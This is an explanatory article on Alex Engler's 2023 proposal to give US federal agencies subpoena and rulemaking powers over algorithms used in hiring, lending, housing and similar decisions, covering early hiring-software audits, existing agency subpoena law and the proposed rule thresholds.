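# Alex Engler's proposal for algorithmic investigation and subpoena powers for US regulators

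## What did Alex Engler propose, and what led him to it?

In August 2023 Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposed that Congress give federal agencies two new powers over the algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, a college place or medical care. The first would let an agency demand the data, code, models and documentation behind such a system. The second would let it write binding rules for a whole category of systems, such as software that screens résumés, if the category met criteria of risk and reach. Engler called the rulemaking instrument the Critical Algorithmic Systems Classification (CASC) and the two powers together the CASC approach. Both powers would go to existing agencies rather than a new regulator, and each agency would use them in the field Congress had already given it. The Department of Housing and Urban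 Development would handle housing algorithms, for example, and the Department of Labor would handle employment algorithms.

Engler came to policy research from data science. According to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's profile *Alex Engler*, he worked as a data scientist at MDRC and the Urban Institute, two social policy research organisations, and for the local government of Washington, DC. He also designed a data science degree at Georgetown University and ran another at the University of Chicago. After Brookings he served on the US National Security Council as director for technology and democracy. In May 2025 he became executive director of a new University of Pennsylvania centre, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Introducing the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy*.

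### Systems, statutes and subpoenas

Engler's proposal covers what he calls "algorithmic decision-making systems" (ADSs), meaning any computational process whose output forms all or part of the basis for a decision or judgment. The term excludes passive infrastructure such as web hosting, and it applies regardless of the method a system uses. In September 2023, he told an interviewer in FedScoop's *A new idea for AI regulation* that the approach should work on decision trees, a decades-old technique that sorts cases by a chain of simple questions, as well as on deep learning and whatever comes after it.

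A US federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it by statute. The statute defines the agency's field, such as consumer credit or workplace discrimination, and lists what the agency may do there. An agency can therefore be responsible for a type of decision but lack the legal power to inspect the software that makes it.

One of those means is the subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. An agency can issue an administrative subpoena itself if a statute authorizes it to. Just Security's *No Warrant, No Problem* explains that many agencies can obtain sensitive information this way without a judge's advance approval or probable cause to suspect a crime. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, notes that recipients don't have to comply unless a court later orders them to.

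Rulemaking is how an agency turns a general statute into detailed, binding requirements. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments, and then issues a final rule, which affected companies can challenge in court.

### The problem as Engler saw it

People such as loan officers and recruiters used to make most of the decisions that civil rights and consumer protection laws govern. Engler told FedScoop that algorithms now make such decisions "primarily, predominantly, overwhelmingly", and that the laws, which date from 30 to 60 years ago, no longer fit neatly.

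In his August 2023 paper for Brookings, Alex Engler writes that agencies often lack the authority to make companies keep their data, code, models and documentation, to subpoena that material, and to set rules for how algorithmic systems are used. They also often lack the technical ability to audit those systems. Each gap makes the others worse. If a vendor has overwritten the model that rejected an applicant last spring, a subpoena will not recover it, and an agency that has never tested such a model has little basis for writing a rule.

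The extent of the shift is less certain than that paper suggests. It states without qualification that algorithms affect or make the majority of decisions in these fields. Engler was more careful seven months earlier in *Testimony of Alex C. Engler*, a statement to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work. He drew much the same conclusion about employment in medium and large businesses, but warned that the survey evidence was limited and hard to interpret precisely. The case for acting does not depend on the exact share, because even a minority of employers can put millions of applicants through the same few products.

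### 2020: datasets first

Engler was concerned about access to company data well before he had a legislative plan. In *The Devil Is in the Data*, Engler (2020) argued that journalists and academics could manage only narrow investigations of technology companies. He also argued that the government would remain ignorant even with a large set of documents, such as the 1.3 million that a House of Representatives committee had just obtained from Apple, Google, Amazon and Facebook. He thought the worst practices were known mainly to data scientists inside such firms, who had learned of them from database queries that were never described in a memo. He suggested that Congress might have to widen administrative subpoenas to reach corporate datasets, and that agencies would need secure storage, analysts and a firewall between regulators and the police.

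Three months later, Engler emphasized powers that agencies already had. The November 2020 elections had left Democrats without clear control of the Senate, and his Brookings paper *How the Biden administration should tackle AI oversight* focused on steps that needed no new law. He still thought a new or expanded technology regulator would be necessary in the long run. He counted about 335 administrative subpoena authorities across the federal government and urged agencies to use them to obtain companies' datasets. He wrote that the models themselves were "far less important" than the underlying data and the model outputs.

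The reasoning was presumably that an investigator who has the applicants' records and scores can count the people the system passed over, and compare groups, without examining the model itself. Outputs are weaker evidence of why a gap between groups arose, or of how the system would treat applicants unlike those in the records. Engler's later lists of what an investigator needs were longer.

### Two audits of hiring software

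Private algorithmic audits offered a way to check algorithms without government power. In these audits, someone outside the development team examines a system for bias, errors or other faults. By early 2021 a small industry was selling them, and Engler assessed two of the first public ones in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*.

Engler thought carefully designed software could be fairer than human recruiters. He cited a 2017 meta-analysis of 28 studies that found no change in hiring discrimination against African Americans over 25 years. But he doubted that vendors had reason to take such care. Fairness testing takes expensive staff time, and clients cannot easily tell a tested product from an untested one when every vendor advertises "unbiased models".

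HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, hired the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of HireVue's software, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. The software scored recorded answers and psychometric games on eight qualities, such as adaptability and dependability, and ranked the candidates. The top group went on to an interview, the bottom group was rejected, and a person reviewed the rest. ORCAA read HireVue's documents, asked staff, a client and outside advocates how the system might fail them, and agreed with the company on a list of remedies.

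ORCAA concluded that the assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias, and reported that they met the main legal standard for fair hiring, in practice the four-fifths rule. The rule compares pass rates between groups. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio is 0.70/0.75, or about 0.93; a ratio below 0.8 is a warning of discriminatory effect. The exercise also revealed a flaw in how HireVue set aside videos for human scoring. About 5% were set aside, at rates that differed by ethnicity, largely because some candidates gave very short answers. HireVue began to score those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap.

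ORCAA wrote that its review of HireVue "was not a comprehensive audit". The review left out the custom assessments that HireVue builds around a client's own performance measures, and ORCAA took the company's word that it had carried out the remedies. Engler added that the auditors had neither analysed HireVue's data independently nor tested its models. He also accused HireVue of misrepresenting the result in a press release while keeping the report behind a nondisclosure agreement. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* also noted that readers had to sign a legal agreement to see the eight-page report.

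HireVue disputed this in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), saying that it had made the report publicly available and that the press release had specified the narrow scope. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said that the company had not limited the auditors' access and that ORCAA had asked to study a single use case. She called that case representative, but ORCAA's report says it was not necessarily so.

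The second audit, of the start-up Pymetrics, went much deeper. Pymetrics had a client's best employees play twelve games, trained a model on how they played, and recommended applicants who played similarly. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe how a team from Northeastern University examined the company's documentation and source code in summer 2020, along with files recording how its data scientists had built seven models for clients. Engler presents this as an examination of seven models, which is accurate for the code, but the team had full datasets for only one and focused mostly on that one.

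The team found that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and did not use race or sex as an input to the models. It then played the part of a dishonest client by feeding in manipulated training data, but it could not produce a biased model that the code failed to flag. The one weak point was that the software did not stop a data scientist from skipping the bias test and releasing a model. To prevent this, Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the team judged a reasonable safeguard.

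This audit also had considerable limits. The auditors had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule as the measure of fairness, and not to examine combined groups such as Black men or Asian women. The audit is good evidence about pass rates across broad groups, but it provides no evidence that the games pick better workers, because the auditors did not investigate whether the games measure anything that matters for job performance.

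### Why paid audits did not satisfy him

Engler used the contrast to make a point about how auditors are paid. Both auditors took payment, but ORCAA depended on its clients for income, while the Northeastern researchers had university posts and received the fee as a grant to the university before they delivered any findings. He argued that an auditing firm has to sell its services, and that this need "will ultimately decide which auditors survive and which fail". Financial auditors face the same temptation, but they also face investors who notice when a company with clean accounts collapses, professional standards that set a minimum for their work, and liability if they help to conceal fraud. Engler found almost none of these checks in algorithmic auditing. A company does not go bankrupt because its hiring software discriminates, and a rejected applicant rarely sees enough data to prove the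 discrimination.

Two cases are weak evidence for that conclusion. If Zuloaga is right that the auditor chose the narrow scope, the lack of an agreed standard for audits explains the difference at least as well as the fee does. Auditors' accounts of the work they lost support Engler better. Cathy O'Neil, ORCAA's founder, told The Markup that companies most often turned her down because their lawyers feared losing "plausible deniability" if she found a fault they could not fix. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the auditing company Parity, had refused jobs where the client demanded to review the audit before its release. Strict auditors therefore lose business even if nobody pressures them to change a finding.

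Engler's proposal began with a definition of an audit. He wrote that an auditor should have unrestricted access to some combination of data, code and trained models, enough to test the system directly, and should examine a representative sample of a vendor's models. The auditor should also control publication, take payment before reporting results, have no other financial tie to the company, and look for signs that the company has doctored what it handed over. He thought the HireVue exercise might count only as a case study or review under this standard.

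The Pymetrics audit would not pass without reservations either. Wilson and colleagues assumed the company's good faith, and four Pymetrics employees are co-authors, although, according to the paper, they neither wrote nor altered the audit's methods or results. Ryan Carrier, whose organisation ForHumanity launched a certification course for auditors, was harsher, calling reports like these two "a consulting gig" in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022).

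New York City later tried a weaker remedy, Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every audit they could find publicly as of early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some of the missing employers may have decided that the law did not cover them, so a missing audit does not necessarily mean an employer broke the law. Still, the low count suggests that requiring employers to commission audits will not make most large employers' systems visible, which is close to what Engler had feared.

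### From existing powers to new ones

An audit, as Engler defines it, requires access to a vendor's code, which the vendor can refuse, so he looked again to the government. In March 2021 he asked the EEOC to explore the limits of its authority to obtain corporate data, and to consider requiring companies to store the data, code and models an auditor would need.

Engler's proposals still relied on existing law when he testified on 31 January 2023 at an EEOC hearing whose title included the phrase "A New Civil Rights Frontier", according to Sidley's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Looks at AI* (2023). He urged the commission to hire data scientists and algorithmic auditors and to use its investigations to audit employment systems. He said it should also acquire and test these systems before any enforcement case arose, much as the National Institute of Standards and Technology tests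 facial recognition software and publishes the results. He pointed to the European Union's draft AI Act, which would require developers to give regulators access to data and documentation.

Hiring more staff would not give agencies powers they lacked by law. By August 2023 Engler was writing that the EEOC could not directly enforce discrimination law against a vendor for developing and selling a discriminatory system, and that several key agencies lacked the subpoena authority to review systems. This led to his request to Congress, which revived an idea he had floated in September 2020. In that article he already wanted regulators to have access to code and datasets; in 2023 he added models, technical documentation and interviews.

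In *Proposing the CASC*, Engler (2023) wrote that he did not believe the CASC approach was the best possible intervention, and that most of the many AI experts he had consulted agreed. He thought it would be better to amend the civil rights and consumer protection laws one by one to account for algorithms, but that this might be politically infeasible. He explained to FedScoop that it would take enormous work from legislators, advocates and experts, and that groups that might be expected to support it could hold back, because a law reopened for amendment can come out weaker. The CASC approach also needs an act of Congress, so his preference for it assumes that legislators might pass one new statute even if they would not safely amend many old ones.

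## What could agencies demand, and what can they demand already?

Engler would give the subpoena power to covered agencies, the federal agencies named in the new law. These agencies could demand the data, code and documentation behind an ADS, as well as its model objects, the saved files that let someone else run a trained model. They could also interview people about how they developed and deployed the system. Developers and deployers would have to comply, as would vendors and contractors where necessary. Including vendors matters because an employer that rents screening software may have only the scores, while the vendor has the model.

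The August 2023 Brookings paper lists four purposes for these demands: auditing a single ADS, reviewing the effects of a whole ADS category, gathering evidence for a rulemaking, and enforcing the resulting rules. Much of this work does not assume that anyone has broken the law. For example, an agency could demand material from every large tenant-screening vendor to learn how their software treats people with old eviction records, without accusing any of them of wrongdoing.

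Engler would let an agency use these powers only on an ADS that significantly affects a process already within the agency's statutory field. The agency would have to notify the company, protect any private data it obtains, and avoid disclosing trade secrets or other intellectual property. Engler does not define a significant effect or say who would hear a company's objections. His thresholds for the number of people affected apply to binding rules and not to subpoenas, so an agency could investigate a start-up whose product it could not yet regulate. This is hard to avoid because the agency may not know how many people a product affects until it has the records. He also suggests exempting these subpoenas from the Paperwork Reduction Act, under which agencies normally need White House clearance before putting the same questions to ten or more people.

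### From a demand to a court order

Engler's 2020 paper cited a count of about 335 administrative subpoena authorities from a 2002 U.S. Department of Justice report to Congress. The department counted every power to compel documents or testimony, whatever its name, and found the statutes so varied that it declined to recommend general reforms. Many agencies hold several of these powers, and the most commonly used one belongs to inspectors general, who use it mainly in criminal investigations. The large total is therefore compatible with Engler's claim that particular agencies cannot examine particular systems.

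Courts ask only whether such a subpoena is reasonable. In *United States v. Powell*, the Supreme Court set four conditions:

- The investigation has a legitimate purpose.
- The information is relevant to that purpose.
- The agency does not already have it.
- The agency has followed the required administrative steps.

The Court had explained its leniency in an earlier case, *Oklahoma Press Publishing Company v. Walling*. An agency issues a subpoena to find out whether it has a case, so a judge cannot insist that it prove one first. Judges also defer to the agency on relevance unless its view is "obviously wrong". A company that alleges bad faith must show bad faith by the institution, not merely by one official.

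A company that objects can ask for a narrower demand or refuse. If it refuses, the agency must go to a federal district court to enforce the demand, either directly or through the Justice Department, depending on the statute. The judge asks the company to explain why it should not have to comply and, if the reasons are inadequate, orders it to do so. The company can appeal that order immediately, but continued refusal is contempt of court. The judge can also attach safeguards to the order, for example to protect trade secrets.

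Suppose the EEOC held the new power and asked a vendor of résumé-screening software for one model, its training data and a year of scores. The purpose would be legitimate, because the EEOC enforces the law on hiring discrimination and the new statute would authorize such reviews. Relevance would be easy to show. The training data would reveal what kinds of people the model had learned to favour, and with the model itself, staff could change one detail of an application, such as a graduation year, and see whether the score changed. The EEOC would be unlikely to have this material already, except perhaps for some applicant records from an earlier case. The remaining condition would be met if the EEOC had given notice and taken the required privacy steps.

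The vendor's best argument would probably be that the subpoena is too broad. A demand for "all data and models" could cover years of discarded versions and data on every client's applicants, and the Supreme Court requires a demand to be reasonably definite and not excessive. The EEOC could answer most of that objection by naming the product, the version and the period. A trade-secret claim would be more likely to restrict who may see the model than to defeat the subpoena.

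### What four agencies can already demand

Engler concedes that his list of covered agencies is debatable. He writes that the CFPB may not need the subpoena power and that the Justice Department may already have enough authority. Under existing statutes, the need appears to vary even more than he acknowledges. The CFPB and the FTC both use civil investigative demands (CIDs), a form of administrative subpoena, while the EEOC and HUD work under older civil rights laws.

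| Agency | What it needs before a demand | What it can obtain | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEOC, under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | A charge of discrimination, from an aggrieved person or a commissioner | Evidence relevant to the charge | Staff who publish the material before proceedings begin commit a crime |
| CFPB | Reason to believe that someone has information relevant to a violation of consumer finance law | Documents, electronic files, data, objects, written answers and testimony, from any person | The demand must state the suspected conduct and the law at issue |
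| HUD | An investigation, which it can open without a complaint | Whatever a party could obtain in a federal civil lawsuit | The same limits as in such a lawsuit |
| FTC | Reason to believe that someone has information relevant to unfair or deceptive practices, or to an antitrust violation | Documents, objects, written answers and testimony, from any person | As for the CFPB; a commissioner must also sign, under a Commission resolution |

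The EEOC has the clearest gap in its powers. Under the U.S. Code, it can copy evidence that is "relevant to the charge under investigation". The Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Shell Oil Co.* (1984) that courts cannot enforce an EEOC subpoena without a valid charge, according to a later appeals decision published by FindLaw. A commissioner can file the charge, so the agency doesn't have to wait for a worker to complain, and some courts interpret relevance broadly. In 2009, the Ninth Circuit enforced a subpoena against FedEx for information that would only help the EEOC draft later requests, because the charge alleged systemic discrimination. But Littler, a law firm that represents employers, notes that other courts have refused demands that the EEOC could not tie to the charge. It lists subpoenas to third parties, which would include most software vendors, among the disputed issues.

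The charge requirement works poorly for algorithms. Engler points out in Brookings' *The AI regulatory toolbox* (2023) that people often cannot tell that an algorithm has treated them wrongly, so they have no reason to complain. A commissioner's charge needs no complainant, but it is still an accusation of discrimination, so it is poorly suited to surveying a market.

The EEOC may already be able to examine hiring software for bias against older applicants without a charge, though not for bias by race or sex. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2022) describes a ruling that the agency's authority under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act does not depend on relevance to a charge.

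After a public hearing, the EEOC can require employers and employment agencies to preserve records relevant to possible discrimination, so Engler's complaint that agencies cannot make companies keep records is also too broad for employment. Such a requirement could cover an employer's scores and applicant data, but not a vendor's old models unless the vendor counted as an employment agency.

The CFPB is much better placed. Its section of the U.S. Code defines documentary material to include electronic files and data in any medium, which should cover a trained model. The FTC's definition in the U.S. Code lists memoranda, charts and other documents without mentioning data. But Engler wrote in October 2023 that a CID gives the FTC legal authority to audit algorithms, which probably explains why he left the FTC off his list. The FTC also has a separate power, under the U.S. Code's *Additional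 powers of Commission*, to gather information about companies' business, conduct and practices.

HUD already has most of the powers Engler wants for housing, although he does not name it among the agencies that may not need the new power. The U.S. Code lets it investigate housing practices to decide whether to bring a complaint, and issue subpoenas for the investigation. Anyone who wilfully disobeys a subpoena faces a fine of up to $100,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A company that ignores a HUD subpoena while waiting for a court order therefore takes a larger risk than one that ignores a civil investigative demand (CID).

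### Vendors that the law does not reach

Engler's two main examples of gaps, hiring software and credit scores, concern liability more than access to evidence. If the EEOC obtained a vendor's model through a third-party subpoena and found it discriminatory, it might still be able to pursue only the employer. Engler writes that sellers of algorithmic credit scores fall outside the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. But the CFPB can send a CID to "any person" with relevant information, so it can already question a score seller while investigating a lender. A new subpoena power would not make either kind of vendor liable, which would take new rules or an amended law.

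One court has since narrowed the gap in employment. In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California allowed a rejected applicant to sue Workday, a vendor of human resources software, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. She rejected his alternative argument that Workday was an employment agency. If other courts accept the agency theory, the EEOC could presumably use it too. But this was a trial court's preliminary ruling, and it depended on the claim that employers had handed part of the hiring decision to the software. A vendor whose product merely organizes applications might still escape liability. The ruling also doesn't affect the exclusion of credit-score sellers, which depends on a different statute.

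In other areas, no agency clearly supervises the algorithms. Engler's example is the software colleges use for admissions and pricing, which he would place under the Department of Education. A subpoena power would add more there than at the CFPB, which could already obtain much of the same kind of material in its own field.

### How far the FTC's power reaches

The FTC's power extends across many fields. Under the U.S. Code, the agency can send a CID to anyone who may have information relevant to unfair or deceptive practices "in or affecting commerce". For example, if it suspected that the developer of a general-purpose chatbot had misled customers about safety, it could demand internal incident records, written answers and testimony from staff. The agencies covered by Engler's proposal would find this harder, because such a chatbot doesn't belong to a single field such as housing or credit.

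However, the statute does not mention models. To obtain one for testing, the FTC would have to treat it as one of the documents or "tangible things" the law covers, which a developer could dispute. Engler's proposal would remove this doubt for the agencies it covers by naming code and model objects.

### Staff, computers and time

Engler's October 2023 article lists five tools that regulators can use to learn about algorithms: audits, disclosure requirements, shared testing arrangements called sandboxes, private firms that monitor and evaluate AI, and information from complainants and whistleblowers. Disclosure requirements take little agency expertise to use, but companies can choose flattering statistics if the rules are vague. An audit lets the agency check a developer's claims itself. Engler cites Australia's competition regulator, which audited the hotel rankings on the travel site Trivago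 and found that they misled consumers.

An audit can range from reading the documentation to inspecting how the system works, what it produces and how people use it. Engler expects more intensive audits to find far more faults, as the 2021 comparison of two hiring audits had suggested. They also require data scientists who know how to evaluate algorithms, and a computing environment with privacy and security protections. That environment has to run the vendor's software and may hold millions of applicants' records, so a breach could harm both the vendor and the applicants. In discussing sandboxes, Brookings warns that keeping companies' systems indefinitely on government computers increases the risk to their intellectual property. The same risk applies to models an agency obtains by subpoena.

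A CID also gives the agency only a snapshot. The company responds by a return date and swears that it has produced all the requested material it holds. If the vendor retrains its model every month, the version under examination may be out of use before the analysts finish. HUD, for example, is supposed to complete an investigation within 100 days of a complaint unless that is impracticable.

Engler wants agencies to keep using subpoenas to monitor systems after binding rules take effect. Repeated subpoenas would still show a system only at particular moments, although a company could contest each subpoena. Continuous monitoring would need something more like a standing duty for companies to store every version and report regularly. That duty would let an agency catch a model that became discriminatory after an update, but the agency would no longer have to justify each request.

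### Cost and political abuse

Critics of broad investigative powers can point to the CFPB's record. Singleton (2026), in *Addressing Civil Investigative Demand Overreach at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a policy analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes demands that cite long lists of laws, reach back many years and barely identify the conduct under investigation. She says compliance costs a small business tens of thousands of dollars to more than $100,000, and some larger businesses over $1 million. A company that objects must first petition the CFPB's own director, who rarely grants relief. The agency keeps its demands confidential but publishes the petitions, so objecting can damage a company's reputation. The CFPB's *Petitions to modify or set aside* gives transparency as the reason for publishing them and says the agency may redact or withhold a petition for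 good cause.

Singleton relies largely on testimony from lawyers and former CFPB staff, which shows that the problems recur but not how common they are. She replies that companies fear retaliation and that public complaints probably understate the problems. Her legal point is stronger: the CFPB's statute already requires each demand to state the suspected conduct and the relevant law, but courts often accept boilerplate.

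Engler's safeguards do little to meet this objection. Giving notice and protecting privacy and trade secrets do not limit the cost of a demand, and his outline does not require an agency to give particular reasons for suspicion. Singleton complains that the CFPB uses CIDs to learn about a market when it suspects no violation, which Engler would explicitly authorize covered agencies to do.

The restriction to an agency's existing field offers more protection, but only against some kinds of political abuse. The Cato Institute recounts how the Department of Homeland Security demanded a man's records from Google within hours after he emailed a federal prosecutor to urge against deporting an Afghan immigrant. Engler's proposal would not let a housing or labour regulator do that, because the records have nothing to do with an ADS in its field. But it would not stop an agency from choosing targets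 within its field for political reasons. One administration could demand a hiring vendor's model to look for bias against Black applicants, and the next could demand it because the vendor had adjusted it to reduce that bias.

On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court made some demands for records easier to challenge. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious non-profit that opposes abortion, for records that included donors' identities. Lower federal courts dismissed the group's lawsuit because no judge had yet ordered it to comply. Oyez's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Platkin* summarizes the unanimous reversal, which held that the group could sue in federal court immediately because the demand itself had injured its freedom of association. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight*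 reported that the justices had found a likely First Amendment violation. But the law firm King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) notes that the Court decided only whether the group could sue, not whether the subpoena was lawful.

The ruling weakens a common defence of administrative subpoenas, that they do no harm until a court enforces them. It probably affects few demands for algorithms. A vendor of hiring software would have to show that a demand for its model discouraged protected speech or association, not just that complying would be expensive. A company whose algorithm selects news or political posts would have a better argument, because the decision may protect editorial judgment, according to King & Spalding.

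Congress could add stronger safeguards to Engler's proposal. The Civil Investigative Demand Reform Act of 2025, a bill that Singleton supports, would let recipients of CFPB demands object to disproportionate expense and go straight to court if the agency rejected their petition. Singleton would also make the agency prove that the cost is proportionate and would have someone outside the agency decide petitions. These safeguards could apply to algorithmic subpoenas without defeating their purpose. The bill would also require a demand to refer to "particular facts". That would be harder to accommodate, because an agency reviewing a whole market is often trying to find out whether such facts exist.

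## How would an investigation lead to binding rules?

After using subpoenas to study an ADS category, an agency could regulate it by giving it the CASC designation. Under the August 2023 Brookings proposal, the agency would have to show three things in the rulemaking:

- Systems of this kind can pose a risk to health care access, to equal opportunity in areas such as education, housing, credit and jobs, or to access to essential services such as banking and emergency help.
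- The category affects enough people, by either of two measures.
- The systems make or influence decisions that the agency already regulates.

The risk test is lenient because the agency only has to show that harm is possible. Most software that screens applicants for something valuable would probably meet it, but a film recommender would not. Engler also distinguishes access to health care from health care itself. Software that approves insurance claims could qualify, but he leaves medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration.

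The first measure of extent is scale, meaning that the category affects more than a set number of US residents. Engler suggests perhaps 500,000 but says no number is definitively correct. The second measure is coverage, meaning that the category affects over 25% of a specific population, such as an occupation or a group that discrimination law protects. Both measures combine all vendors' systems in the category.

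In an invented example, employers use shift-scheduling software on 30,000 of an occupation's 100,000 members. The software falls far short of the scale threshold of 500,000 people but meets the coverage threshold of 25%, because it affects 30% of the occupation. The agency needs only one of the two. With these thresholds, coverage is easier to meet than scale only for populations under two million, since 25% of two million is 500,000, so the coverage test adds nothing for a group as large as American women.

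The result also depends on how the agency defines the occupation and the category of software. If it counted 50,000 trainees as members of the occupation, and none of them used the software, coverage would fall to 20% and the category would not qualify. Engler lets the agency decide which systems play largely the same role, so it could also reach a higher total by defining the category broadly. A company that opposed a rule would probably challenge both definitions.

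### Does the size threshold protect start-ups?

Engler argues that the extent test would in effect exempt innovative small businesses, because a new category would take time to reach the threshold. This would exempt new kinds of product, but not small companies in general. He estimated in the 2021 Brookings paper on audits that employment algorithms together affect tens of millions of people. If the EEOC had already regulated résumé screening, a three-person company entering that market would have to follow the rules from its first sale. A large company that invented a new category would get the same grace period as a start-up.

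A start-up in a new category could also lose its protection because a rival grew. The coverage test could apply to a specialised product very early, because in an occupation of 4,000 people, just over 1,000 users would pass 25%. Engler describes the effect more exactly in his shorter article, as a "functional exemption" for small businesses that create new uses for algorithms.

Counting each company separately would protect small vendors better, but then dozens of them could together reject hundreds of thousands of people without any facing a rule. An agency could instead give small vendors more time or simpler paperwork. The Regulatory Flexibility Act would already require the agency to examine a rule's effect on small entities, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

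### What the rules could require

Engler lists eight matters on which an agency could set rules for a designated category. The agency would choose only those that address the risks it had shown, and the rules could bind vendors as well as the companies that use their software. His 2021 criteria for audits and the examples in his 2022 Brookings article on EEOC guidance, *The EEOC wants to make AI hiring fairer for people with disabilities*, suggest what evidence could justify such rules for hiring software.

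| Matter | What a rule could require | Evidence that could support it in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell people that a system is assessing them | Applicants who never requested an accommodation because they did not know that software would score them |
| Transparency and explainability | Explain how the system works and how it reached a particular result | Rejections that neither the vendor nor the employer can explain |
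| Correction of data | Let people see and correct the data about them | Files in which the software misread dates or qualifications |
| Efficacy and robustness | Meet numerical performance standards, with tests before and during use | Scores that do not predict job performance, or accuracy that declines over time |
| Non-discrimination | Avoid discrimination and disparate impact, meaning unequal effects on protected groups | Unequal pass rates, or lower scores for equally successful employees from one group |
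| Data privacy | Keep sensitive data from exposure | Model outputs that reveal applicants' health information |
| Human alternative | Offer a process without the algorithm when a person gives a reasonable justification | Qualified people who score badly because of a speech impediment or limited dexterity |
| Storage | Keep data, code, models and documentation for a set period | Vendors that have overwritten the models behind past decisions |

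Some of this evidence would not appear in a vendor's data. For example, an applicant with a visual impairment who abandons an online test leaves no score, so the agency would need interviews as well as files.

States have since adopted rules on some of these matters. Illinois has required notice about AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). California requires employers to keep automated-decision data for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025).

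The non-discrimination rule would probably cause the most conflict. Under the EEOC's existing guidelines on employee selection, a vendor can defend a test with unequal results by showing that it predicts success at work. Engler wrote in 2021 that this defence was unreasonable for machine learning systems because they are predictive by definition. But a model built to predict can still predict badly. His better argument concerns what a model predicts. A salesperson's total sales may depend on which leads the manager hands out, so a model can predict sales accurately and still reproduce the manager's favouritism. A CASC rule could make vendors justify the measure of success they chose. Read literally, Engler's wording would prohibit any disparate impact, including some that an employer can now justify.

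If a company broke the rules, the agency could seek court orders to stop (injunctions), civil penalties, and restitution for the people affected. Engler does not suggest amounts.

Engler excludes systems that governments build for themselves, but not those they buy from private companies. He also excludes most physical products, such as cars, because they have their own regulators, and software that developers share for free, including open-source software. A vendor that sold a hiring product built on a free model would presumably still have to comply. An employer that used a free résumé screener on its own applicants is a harder case, because nobody sold the software but the use is commercial.

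Engler concedes that one generic procedure for such different fields would probably be inefficient. His list of eight matters suits hiring, where software judges one person at a time, better than it suits rent-setting software, one of his examples of an important algorithm. If many landlords follow the same program's recommendations, tenants may pay more even if the program treats each of them equally and accurately. None of the eight matters directly covers coordinated prices, so the government would have to rely on other laws, such as antitrust law.

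### Discovery and review

Engler explained the process to FedScoop using hiring software as his main example. In the first of four stages, the EEOC would identify a category, such as résumé screening, and document why it might meet the criteria. The agency can do some of this without new powers. In its 2022 guidance, it had already described a language model that could penalise applicants for a gap in employment during medical treatment, and a personality test whose question about optimism could screen out qualified people with depression.

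In the second stage, the EEOC would use subpoenas to find out how common such faults are across the market. Public information would not be enough. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* describes a survey of public statements by 18 vendors, which found that they rarely disclosed their methods. A vendor may also build hundreds or thousands of models a year, because each client and job can have its own. In his 2021 paper, Engler suggests sampling them, perhaps by drawing separately from game-based and interview-based models, or from models for sales and customer service jobs. Staff could then compare scores between groups, check whether successful employees from each group had received fair scores, and look for errors in how the vendor cleaned its data.

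By this point the software may have been rejecting people unfairly for years. Engler accepts that his approach is "inherently retroactive". The extent test adds to the delay because the agency cannot designate a category until it affects many people. The thresholds do not apply to subpoenas, however, so the agency could begin its review earlier.

Engler proposes adding a few rights that would apply to every algorithm from the start: disclosure, non-discrimination and honest advertising. Individuals could enforce these rights in court. A job applicant could prove a disclosure violation fairly easily by showing that nobody had mentioned the hiring software. Discrimination would be much harder to prove without hiring data about other candidates. Adding these rights would also make the bill broader and probably harder to pass.

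### Writing the rule

If the evidence met the three criteria, the EEOC would propose to designate the category and set minimum standards. This would greatly expand its powers. Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination based on race or sex, allows the EEOC to issue "procedural regulations" but not to set binding performance standards for hiring software. Separate laws govern its powers over age and disability discrimination.

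The original Brookings paper called for "formal" rulemaking by mistake, and a correction later removed the word. Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, explain that formal rulemaking involves a trial-like hearing, whereas the usual procedure is to publish a draft and take public comments. Even the usual procedure would be awkward here, because the EEOC would have to justify its rule in public without disclosing vendors' trade secrets, perhaps by publishing combined results for the whole market.

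Rulemaking would also be slow. Engler cites the GAO study, in which 16 rules took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. GAO warned that its sample did not represent all agencies and rules. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a lower average from the advocacy group Public Citizen, about 2.5 years for economically significant rules. That average rose to over four years when the agency had first issued an advance notice, a step that may indicate a complicated or disputed rule. California's rules on hiring software took a similar amount of time. The state's Civil Rights Council had been considering them since at least 2022, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2025), and they took effect in October 2025.

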